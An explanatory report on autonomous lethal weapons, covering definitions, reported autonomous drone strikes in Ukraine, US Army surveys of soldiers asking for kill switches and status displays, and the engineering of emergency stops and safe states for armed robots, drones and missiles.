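# Human control and kill switches on autonomous lethal weapons: what soldiers ask for

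## Autonomous weapons and the people who operate them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select targets and attack them by itself after a person has switched it on. US Department of Defense policy defines it in much the same way, as a system that can do this "without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many governments and scholars share it, and a UN expert group has agreed on a close variant.

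A weapon can "select" a target without artificial intelligence or anything like judgement. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", for instance the radar signature of a type of vehicle. A landmine does this with a single trigger, so the definition includes weapons that are decades old. Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad for many debates because, read literally, it could cover a combat dog or even a soldier. Narrow definitions also cause problems. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous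 weapons.

The ICRC excludes some machines that news reports often call autonomous weapons. A drone does not qualify merely because it navigates by itself or locks onto a target a person has already picked. Software that recommends targets to people does not qualify either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for a broader definition in which software that picks targets and directs drones at them is itself a weapon, because the decision to strike happens in the software rather than in the drone.

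### One attack from start to finish

Soldiers call the steps of an attack (find, identify, track, decide, fire and assess) the kill chain. A brigade might try to destroy an enemy radar with a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it.

Before launch, people do nearly everything. Reconnaissance picks up signs of the radar. A commander judges whether an attack is lawful and worth making, then chooses the weapon, the search area and the time window. An operator loads the map and the target profile and launches the weapon. If the weapon will be out of contact after launch, this is the last chance for a person to prevent a bad strike. The ICRC concludes that because the user cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where, the commander has to judge in advance every strike it could make across the whole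 area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and US rules leave it unclear whether that approval covers individual tanks the swarm then hunts down.

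During flight the munition detects a signal, compares it with the profile, follows the source and dives. If there is a radio link and enough time, the operator can look at the camera image, approve or forbid the attack, call it off, or send the weapon elsewhere. Without a link, the software carries out the same steps alone.

After the strike, someone has to find out what the weapon hit and decide whether to attack again. An operator with a video feed has watched up to the moment of impact, but a unit without one needs a second drone, a satellite or a patrol to see the result. People can't undo the strike, but they can investigate it and use what they learn to change the next one.

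### From remote control to no contact

What people do between launch and impact varies widely between weapons. Remotely flown drones, such as the small first-person-view (FPV) drones that both armies in Ukraine use in huge numbers, are at one end of the range. A pilot steers the drone to its target using its live camera feed. CSIS counts three to six people in a typical strike of this kind: a pilot for each drone, someone watching sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

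Under control by consent, or a "human in the loop", software searches for and tracks targets, but the weapon attacks only if a person approves. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets on their own, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must make the final decision on each attack.

Under supervision, also called control by exception or a "human on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a person objects in time. The standard case is air defence in automatic mode. A close-in weapon system, the rapid-fire gun that protects a warship, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it while an operator watches and can cancel or suspend the attack. Navies accept this because a missile may leave only seconds to respond. Control by exception can look identical to control by consent on the operator's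 screen, but if the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs consent holds its fire, while a supervised one shoots.

Weapons with the least human control have no contact with an operator after launch. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them without human help. It arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, and it predates the current debate about AI by more than thirty years.

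These modes describe how people use a machine, and the same machine can be used in more than one. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in, but the interview suggests that units ran it with an operator "in the loop". Other cases fall between the modes. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path and prioritise targets by computer vision even after losing the pilot's signal.

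### Orders and law

The operator runs or watches the weapon in use. The commander orders its use, and may be beside the operator or far away. When an attack breaks the law, as the ICRC points out, investigators normally look at both the person who fired and the officer who gave the order. An autonomous weapon complicates this because the person who launched it may not have known what it would strike.

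Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where, against whom and with how much force its members may fight. US Department of Defense policy applies them to everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon. Air-defence units also work under a shorter order that sets how readily they should shoot. Under "weapons tight", a crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, while under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. "Weapons free" raises the risk of friendly fire because the crew may fail to identify a friendly aircraft whose identification transponder is broken.

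Above these orders stands international humanitarian law, the law of war, which places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack:

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm one expects would be excessive for the military advantage one expects.
- Precaution: take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

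The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. Its practical worry is that a stored target profile does not capture changes in context well. A sensor can recognise a radar, which is a military object wherever it stands. But a warehouse is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it for war, and a soldier gains protection as soon as they surrender.

### Where use stands in late 2026

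The ICRC finds that, mines aside, militaries still typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching in real time.

The war in Ukraine is pushing past those limits, largely because of jamming. Radio noise can cut the link between a pilot and a drone, and the obvious remedy is a drone that doesn't need it. Ukrainian units took a first step in 2025. The newsletter Trench Art reports that they began using AI on a large scale that year to steer FPV drones through the last stretch of flight, after the pilot has chosen the target.

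Russia went further in February 2025, when it deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. An AI version of the Molniya, a plywood attack drone with a range of up to 40 km, followed in 2026. The ordinary Molniya needs a pilot and a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that the AI version carries a camera and a computer but no control antenna, so Ukraine has no link to jam and no signal to detect. On 3 July, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russia was now using the AI Molniya en masse. He is most worried about its price. In an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026), he said that Russia had put AI on its cheapest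 drone, while Ukraine had prototypes but no drone cheap enough to match it.

The United States is more guarded. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a doctrine, revised in April 2026, that includes the possibility that fast-moving wars will require "completely autonomous systems". The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

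How widely autonomous weapons have been fielded depends on how "autonomous" is defined. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but later in the same paper states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements can both be true if "end-to-end autonomy" means that a machine plans its own route and works out how to strike, while "fully autonomous" means only that it finds and attacks a type of object unaided. The common definition of an autonomous weapon requires only the latter.

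Two reported attacks have come to represent the change. Matthew Sparkes reported the first in *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026. His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), describes the source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. In Small Wars Journal's retelling, *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the drones were in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode",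 with no video feed or other link, and his company has not repeated the trial.

"Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told the magazine. That is a looser instruction than weapons free, under which a crew still spares whatever it recognises as friendly. If he described it accurately, the safety of Ukrainian troops and any civilians depended entirely on which area was chosen. But the account comes from one manufacturer, two years after the event, and because the drones sent back no video, the count of the dead must come from another observer. This also may not have been the first such attack. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took the drones to be fully autonomous, but their manufacturer disputes this.

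The second case has more physical evidence. On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), drawing on the regional administration, reported at the time that two people were dead and nine wounded, among them an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August, *The New York Times* reported that an experimental AI system had been controlling the drone.

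Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from that investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, along with code showing which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

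The missing antenna and the radio silence make it very unlikely that someone was piloting the drone remotely. They do not show that the drone picked its own target, since a drone following stored terrain images to a fixed point would look much the same from outside. The claim that it did is based on the code, as interpreted by experts on one side of the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack does not appear in the article.

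The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to find the propane tanks by itself, but it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. Even on this Ukrainian account, the drone did not pick out the people it killed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". One could answer that they selected a petrol station in a city, which is much more specific than a category, and that the machine chose only where on the site to aim. A pilot with a video link might have steered clear of the building or seen the civilians and turned away, but perhaps not if ordered to burn the station.

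The crew of a weapon like the AI Molniya doesn't have to do anything after launch, and cannot intervene. The pilot of an FPV drone can break off the attack until the last moments, as long as the link holds, but the drone ties up three to six people. Soldiers in a US Army survey wanted to be able to stop an autonomous weapon, overrule it, see what it is doing and have a say in when it kills, and they did not want controls that slow the unit down. They want more control and less work, but most ways of giving them more control take up somebody's attention during a fight.

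## What soldiers say they want

Most of the evidence for these wishes comes from one small group, the US Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory. It is part of the Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, and works alongside the engineers who design the weapons. Its researchers went to exercises where soldiers were trying out drones and armed robots, and asked the soldiers what an autonomous weapon should be like. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present the answers as preliminary and write that one of their main aims was to find out which questions to ask.

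### Who answered

The team questioned more than 130 soldiers between December 2023 and September 2024, some in person after exercises and others online. Most were American. The team used four questionnaires, two of them very small.

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Form | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems | 88 | 15 free-text questions | Opinions and advice for engineers who develop fully autonomous weapons |
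| Robotic Assets | 140 | 10 statements to agree or disagree with | Robots on the battlefield, not necessarily armed |
| AI Confidence | 22 | 18 questions, each answered with a percentage | How confident an AI must be before the soldier acts, for three targets (a human, a four-legged robot, a vehicle) at different steps of the kill chain |
| Weapons Tight / Weapons Free (a pilot) | 10 | 16 questions, each answered with a percentage | How confident an AI must be when the unit is under each of these two orders |

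The counts add up to 260, so presumably many soldiers filled in more than one form. The requests for stops, status displays and control over killing must come mainly from the 88 people who answered in free text, since the other three forms collected only ratings and percentages.

Conditions at the exercises limited the demographic information the team could collect. The researchers used a convenience sample, questioning whoever was available. Soldiers who spend weeks testing new robots may be keener on them than the average soldier, or more aware of their faults. Without the respondents' ranks, ages and jobs, researchers cannot adjust the results for either possibility.

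### What they asked for

Mezzacappa (2025) presented the soldiers' advice under three headings at a defence-industry conference in March, in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*. The first covers requests for a weapon that is simple to use, works reliably and does not slow the unit down, which Mezzacappa marks as the most frequent responses. The second, "controllability", covers kill switches, self-destruct devices, emergency stops and a display of system status. Under the third, "lethality control", Mezzacappa notes that soldiers wanted to control lethality but did not want the control to be burdensome.

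The first heading in the numbered list ranks first by frequency. It is hard to tell whether the others are also ranked, because the slide mentions frequency only for the first and the team has published no counts. The number who asked for a kill switch could be five of the 88, or fifty. The paper refers readers to appendices of free-text answers so they can draw their own conclusions, but the published version has no appendices.

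Even counts of soldiers' answers would need careful interpretation, because people filling in a blank form write down what comes to mind. Soldiers who have carried badly designed equipment will think of simplicity, while those who assume that every weapon has an off switch may not think to ask for one.

The paper makes more of control than the slides do, and it suggests a way to fit the two together. Soldiers judged the weapon as a whole rather than its AI, and they asked about weight, power, ruggedness and ease of use "just as with any other conventional armament". Mezzacappa and colleagues then list what soldiers required of autonomous weapons in particular:

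- The weapon must sense accurately and tell targets from everything else.
- It must show its status, what its algorithms have concluded and how they got there.
- Commanders and operators must be able to control it throughout the kill chain, above all with emergency stops.

Soldiers may have mentioned simplicity and reliability most often because they want them in all their equipment. The requests for stops and status displays are the ones that give engineers new information about autonomous weapons.

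Most of the soldiers wanted such a weapon held at company level or higher, where experienced leaders could supervise it and lend it to platoons or weapons squads as needed. They wanted it to scout, provide covering fire, carry supplies and casualties, and lead the way on dangerous routes. Some also wanted it to make first contact with the enemy. They saw it as a way to make a unit stronger and more likely to survive, with less work for its members, not as a teammate or a substitute for a soldier. They had less confidence in its ability to move around the battlefield or provide security.

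The soldiers wanted a single device for flying, aiming and firing that would work with ATAK, the map application American troops already use. They liked full-screen displays, joysticks and controllers like those of a games console. They were sceptical of voice commands, given the chaos of battle, and did not want the screen to overload the operator.

Requests for a joystick are odd for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The form was about fully autonomous weapons, but many respondents were probably picturing a machine that they would steer or that would need their approval before firing. Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that future surveys need to distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons more clearly. The distinction particularly affects how to read the requests for a kill switch, which would be just an extra button on the controller of a drone that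 a soldier is already flying, but would require a radio link on a weapon like the AI Molniya, whose designers left one out.

The soldiers disagreed about whether to use such weapons. Some would never use one. Others would accept one only if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify, target and engage on its own. They were generally more comfortable with AI that detects, identifies and watches than with AI that kills. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not say how many people held each position, but they report that respondents on the whole encouraged the development of these weapons.

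### How sure the machine has to be

In their free-text answers, soldiers wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90% of the time. Some asked for 100% accuracy in recognising friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. On the forms that asked for percentages, soldiers required the AI to report at least 60% confidence before they would act, and the mean was between 70% and 80%.

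These figures seem to conflict. If an AI's confidence matches how often it is right, its calls at 75% confidence are wrong one time in four, well short of 90% accuracy, let alone 100%. One possible explanation is that the percentage forms covered several steps of the kill chain, and a soldier can reasonably keep tracking a vehicle on a 70% guess but would want more certainty before firing. Another is that the forms were about when the *soldier* would act, and someone who expects to check the target personally can accept a less certain machine.

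The published figures cannot settle this, because Mezzacappa and colleagues give only one overall range. They do not separate tracking from firing or people from vehicles, or report whether soldiers demanded more certainty under weapons tight than under weapons free, which the ten-person pilot was meant to find out. They also warn that the thresholds deserve caution with so few respondents. An engineer might fairly decline to design a weapon around them. The demand for 100% is not a usable specification either, since no sensor or soldier meets it, but it does show that some soldiers would not accept even one death on their own side in exchange for having the weapon.

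### Why they want control

"Make sure the thing doesn't kill me" is one of the comments on Mezzacappa's slides. Soldiers who hesitated to accept autonomous weapons doubted that the weapons would be safe for friendly troops, avoid harming civilians, or be effective against the enemy. They wanted an emergency stop to prevent friendly fire and collateral damage.

They also expected the weapons to fail because of malfunctions, bad weather, short battery life or lost network connections, and they thought a machine would adapt poorly to unexpected events.

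These worries had some basis in the laboratory's own events. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion study of 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire. In one live-fire event, 18 soldiers used drones to drop training rounds on fixed targets, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six others trained with a four-legged robot that carried a gun. The robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six were able to zero the weapon (adjust its sights) and complete a round of practice. A stop button is useful to soldiers near such a robot whether or not it has any AI. The survey drew on the same kinds of events in the same period, so some of its respondents may well have seen these failures.

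Soldiers in the survey expected autonomous weapons to reduce their workload, but their answers also indicated that they would need to stay physically close to the weapon and be more vigilant than usual to make sure it was working correctly. Doing so would use up at least some of the time and attention the weapon was supposed to save.

Soldiers might relax a little if they had more information. They wanted to know how the weapon tells friend from foe, how accurate it is, how often it has succeeded and failed on similar missions, and its safe and effective ranges. Decision-makers most wanted to use the weapon themselves in many conditions, including adverse ones. If they couldn't, they valued the word of soldiers who had. They also asked for test results from third parties with no stake in the weapon. The researchers recommend building databases of these results for commanders and operators.

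### What the survey left open

Few respondents had probably had much experience with what they were judging. Mezzacappa and colleagues want future questionnaires to ask about specific functions of specific weapons after soldiers have used them or at least seen a demonstration, to rely less on soldiers' "abstract theoretical speculations". They also found their own questions too hard to read and answer.

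The researchers also had trouble measuring trust. They wrote a new questionnaire for the companion study because the existing ones came mainly from civilians and young military personnel with little operational experience. Its questions included whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" to provide covering fire or carry out orders to kill. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, produced four groups. Three made sense: whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive statements about trust whose results ran opposite to what was expected. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and they blamed some confusing questions that asked two things at once.

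Mezzacappa listed follow-up work under way in March 2025: a study of controllers, a review of planned menus and displays, and a comparison of three ways to divide the work among a crew. The comparison included NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Studies of override functions and of what a targeting display needs when communications lag were still being planned. Those two studies would be the most relevant to what the soldiers had asked for, but no results from them appear to be public as of December 2026. The analysis of the audio and video recordings from the six events was also unfinished when the trust paper came out.

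### Other soldiers, and civilians

The US Army has long funded research on these attitudes. Its research office paid for a 2008 online survey of the public, robotics researchers, policymakers and military personnel on what they would accept from robots capable of lethal force. The survey was part of a project to design software that would keep such robots within the laws of war. Later studies used different questions and different kinds of respondents, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the studies can still show whether the Armaments Center's respondents were unusual.

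In most of these studies, support drops when a machine becomes free to use force. The most detailed military figures come from *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020), which reports a survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Almost all were between 18 and 24. The survey asked whether they would deploy in a team with robots on a combat mission, and described four kinds of robot.

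Only 3.3% of the cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot if a human operator controlled its every function. This rose to 6% if the robot stayed under human control but could perform some preprogrammed functions alone. When the robot could use force by preprogrammed rules in a predefined area, 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it. Galliott and Wyatt report that a majority would refuse to deploy with a fully autonomous robot.

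Their own breakdown does not quite support that. Respondents who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling made up 41.9% of the Navy group, 48.2% of the Army group and 50% of the Air Force group, or about 47% overall. Galliott and Wyatt may have counted undecided cadets as refusals. Elsewhere, they add the unsure to the unwilling when they report that almost 52% of Army cadets were uncomfortable with the preprogrammed robot. It is safer to say that nearly half would refuse to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon, while 13.2% were fully willing.

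Senior American officers show the same preference for some human control. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine versions of a story in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war against a peer, and rated their trust after each one. Nine features of the technology varied at random, including its purpose, precision, autonomy and the number of civilians killed. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected the rating.

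Officers trusted AI most when it was highly precise, was used for something other than strikes, remained under some human control and was regulated internationally. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for technologies with maximum precision, 0.59 for those with moderate precision and 0.68 for those used to collect intelligence. The study was mainly about AI in high-level military decisions, and it did not test a stop button or a status display. It therefore supports the view that soldiers want control in general, but doesn't show which means of control they want.

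Lushenko (2024) also told a general audience, in *Trust but verify*, that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. The officers' published averages look milder, since all of those just quoted are above the middle of the scale, even the one for moderate precision. The officers had reservations about particular kinds of AI, but they leaned towards trust.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasoning. *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024) reports on 18 interviews of about an hour each that a research group in Estonia held between July and September 2021. The interviewees were fourteen officers, from second lieutenant to lieutenant general, two non-commissioned officers and two civil servants. Eight had some familiarity with unmanned ground vehicles, and the other ten knew little about robotics or AI.

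Almost all the soldiers doubted that AI could tell fighters from civilians, especially in cities, where fighters may blend in with the population. Most wanted a human to make the final decision to kill, and they held the commander who gives the order responsible for the result. However, a machine does not get tired or frightened, so it might sometimes identify targets more reliably than an exhausted soldier.

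The Estonians were less hopeful than the Americans about workload. They thought autonomous weapons might need more people than a traditional force, including technicians and legal advisers to interpret what the machines were doing. Many would rather have spent the money on conventional equipment. They gave these views before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before cheap drones became central to the war, so they might answer differently today.

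#### Practical worries and moral ones

The military groups agree most about accuracy and the safety of their own side. Over 86% of the Australian cadets rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as an important risk, and 83% rated safety that way. Between 83% and 89% said it was important to them that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies or civilians. Fewer than 12% said the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants, which Galliott and Wyatt took as a sign that the cadets needed more training in ethics.

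The cadets also worried more about losing human control (important to 75.5%) than about who would be accountable for the consequences (59.4%). Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets feared a machine "going rogue" more than questions of military accountability, which officers have to deal with anyway. The answers from Picatinny are similar, in that a soldier who asks for an emergency stop is more concerned with preventing an accident than with assigning blame for it.

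Attitudes can differ between a country's services. In Australia, 14% of Army cadets flatly refused to deploy with the preprogrammed robot, compared with 7.8% of Navy cadets. In the United States, the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says* reports no significant differences between branches in which factors matter for accepting autonomous systems. The university presents this as agreement across the branches, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, particularly in a small study.

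Civilians set roughly the same limit as soldiers. In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". In every country, they rated the autonomous defence system the least appropriate.

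The last-placed system still averaged at or above the midpoint of the seven-point scale in every country except the United Kingdom, where its average of 3.89 was close to neutral. (Jungherr and colleagues at one point give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) Describing the weapon as defensive may have raised its ratings, since people tend to accept defensive weapons more easily, and the researchers expect that an offensive one would have met more principled opposition.

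They also measured that opposition directly by asking how strongly people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly were less willing to accept the autonomous weapon, but their view of AI's benefits in general predicted acceptance about four times as strongly. The moral objection barely predicted acceptance of military AI as a whole. Many civilians therefore seem to judge these weapons partly by whether they expect the technology to work well, and may be closer to the soldiers than the public debate about "killer robots" suggests.

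Other surveys found civilians less permissive. A European study led by the Estonian Military Academy found that most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only if a human controlled them at all times, according to Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022). Pekarev also analysed six focus groups held in Estonia in spring 2021 with 53 ordinary citizens, whose concerns were much like those of the military interviewees. They generally liked the idea of robots defending Estonia in place of its soldiers, but would rather be attacked by humans than by robots.

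Some of this variation comes from differences in the questions. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which opposition among Americans fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remotely operated ones. Soldiers are the ones these weapons would protect, so a question may understate their support if it omits that protection, or overstate it if it omits the risk of friendly fire.

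### Saying and doing

How soldiers use a machine does not always match what they say about it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes US crews who operated armed robotic vehicles together with a manned one in live-fire gunnery and field exercises. The crews often reached qualifying scores, but their trust in this arrangement was low to moderate, and they did many tasks by hand even after substantial training on the automated functions.

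These crews did work by hand that they could have handed over, even though soldiers in the Picatinny survey asked for simplicity and little burden. They may have valued control more than convenience when they had to choose, or doing the job by hand may have been quicker than learning the new menus. A questionnaire that lets people ask for both control and convenience cannot show which they would give up first.

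Lushenko (2023) points out in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI weapons they do not trust. They may have orders to use them, or believe the enemy will gain an advantage if they don't. The cadet who told Galliott and Wyatt that he would not deploy beside an autonomous weapon was answering a hypothetical question, and as a lieutenant he may not have that choice.

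Experience can also change what people want. In Estonia, interviewees who had worked with unmanned vehicles were more optimistic about them than those who had not. At Picatinny's live-fire events, the people who used the drones saw three of them break. None of these studies was designed to question Ukrainian and Russian drone crews, who know the most about such weapons in combat, and the nine-country survey did not include either country.

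## Emergency stops, kill switches and self-destruct devices

Soldiers in the Picatinny survey asked for kill switches, self-destruct devices and emergency stops. Soldiers often use "kill switch" for any of the three, but engineers have to distinguish between them because each one stops something different.

An emergency stop immediately puts the machine in a safe state, usually so that someone can restart it. On an armed ground robot, it could halt the tracks, stop the gun from firing, or do both. The designer has to decide which, because a stationary robot can still shoot and a moving one can run somebody over even if its gun is disabled. A kill switch disables the whole weapon but leaves it intact. A self-destruct device destroys the weapon, either on command or automatically when a set condition is met, such as the end of a time limit.

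A disabled weapon can still be captured, which is one reason to destroy it instead. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) notes that unmanned machines hold sensitive information and that whoever captures one may reuse it. Ukrainian officials learned a good deal about the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia from its unencrypted computer. A small explosive charge beside the computer might have prevented this.

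### The red button in a factory

Most of what engineers know about emergency stops comes from presses, conveyor lines and industrial robots. The international standard for them, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard and that a person triggers with a single action. It must work at all times and override everything else the machine does, without impairing other protections such as fire suppression. Once triggered, it stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may work before the reset, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

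Engineers sort stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to brake the machine, then cuts it once the machine is still. A category 2 stop is controlled and leaves the power available, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1, quoted in a JVL motor manual, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 0 is the obvious choice for a robot's gun, since a gun that fires electrically can't fire without power. Category 1 may be better for its tracks, because a heavy vehicle that suddenly loses power can keep rolling.

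ISO also wants people to be able to press the button without first considering what will happen, so that a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller can stop the machine immediately. But the rule makes sense only if a stopped machine is safer than a running one, and ISO exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An emergency stop would increase the risk for some weapons at some moments.

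### What counts as a safe state

A Department of Defense guide defines a "safe state" in two ways. The glossary defines it as a state in which the machine can do no harm to humans or anything else, while the main text defines it as one that poses "an acceptable level of risk for the operational mode and environment". By the second definition, an armed weapon is unsafe in storage but safe ("except to the enemy", the guide adds) while it engages a target. Only the second definition is usable in combat, and it implies that the state a weapon should stop in depends on the situation.

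It also fits the way the US military handles safety. Under the standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers look for hazards, judge how severe and how likely each is, eliminate those they can and reduce the rest. A designated authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The worse the accident software could cause and the more control it has over the machine, the more closely engineers scrutinise it. The 2021 guide adds recommendations for unmanned machines, including an abort function that puts the machine into a safe state. Programme offices can depart from these recommendations if they document why.

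A ground robot is usually safe when it stands still with its gun unpowered, but this depends on where it stops. In one of the department's examples, a vehicle loses contact and rolls down a slope into people or other vehicles. Brakes that clamp when the power fails would prevent that, but a robot halted in a narrow street can still trap the vehicles behind it under fire. In another example, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped and the boat went into its preset safe state, spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have stopped it sooner.

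An aircraft cannot stop in midair unless it can hover, and a fixed-wing drone that loses power has to come down somewhere. Its safe state therefore has to keep it flying, whether it circles, returns home, or heads for a landing or crash site that the operator chose earlier.

A missile in flight has even fewer options, because it will hit something whether it turns aside or breaks up. Test ranges have worked out this problem in detail, because the missiles they launch may go astray. For US ranges, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires a system that stops all propulsion that could carry the vehicle to a protected area, keeps the debris within a small footprint and avoids detonating the propellant. For aircraft, the council suggests that forcing the control surfaces into a position that ends controlled flight may be better than using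 explosives. Ranges keep people out of the area where debris could fall, which an army usually can't do on a battlefield.

An emergency stop is hardest to provide for a gun that gives covering fire. If the gun stops while soldiers are crossing open ground, the enemy can shoot at them freely. Stopping a warship's close-in gun is similarly dangerous when a missile is seconds away. A control that blocks fire only in certain directions may work better than one that stops the gun completely. The Department of Defense recommends physical or software limits that keep a gun from pointing at its own vehicle. A crew could use similar limits to protect a sector where friendly troops are moving while the gun keeps firing elsewhere.

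### Two accidents with drone boats

Two US Navy tests off California went wrong within weeks of each other in 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the unmanned boat's engine came on. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water, and he or she declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation had found that the unmanned boat "received an inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction.

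The factory rules cover unwanted starts, such as this accident, as well as failures to stop. If the crew had used a stop that cut the engine's power and stayed engaged until someone reset it, the command should have had no effect, wherever it came from. The published accounts do not mention whether the boat had such a control or whether anyone had used it.

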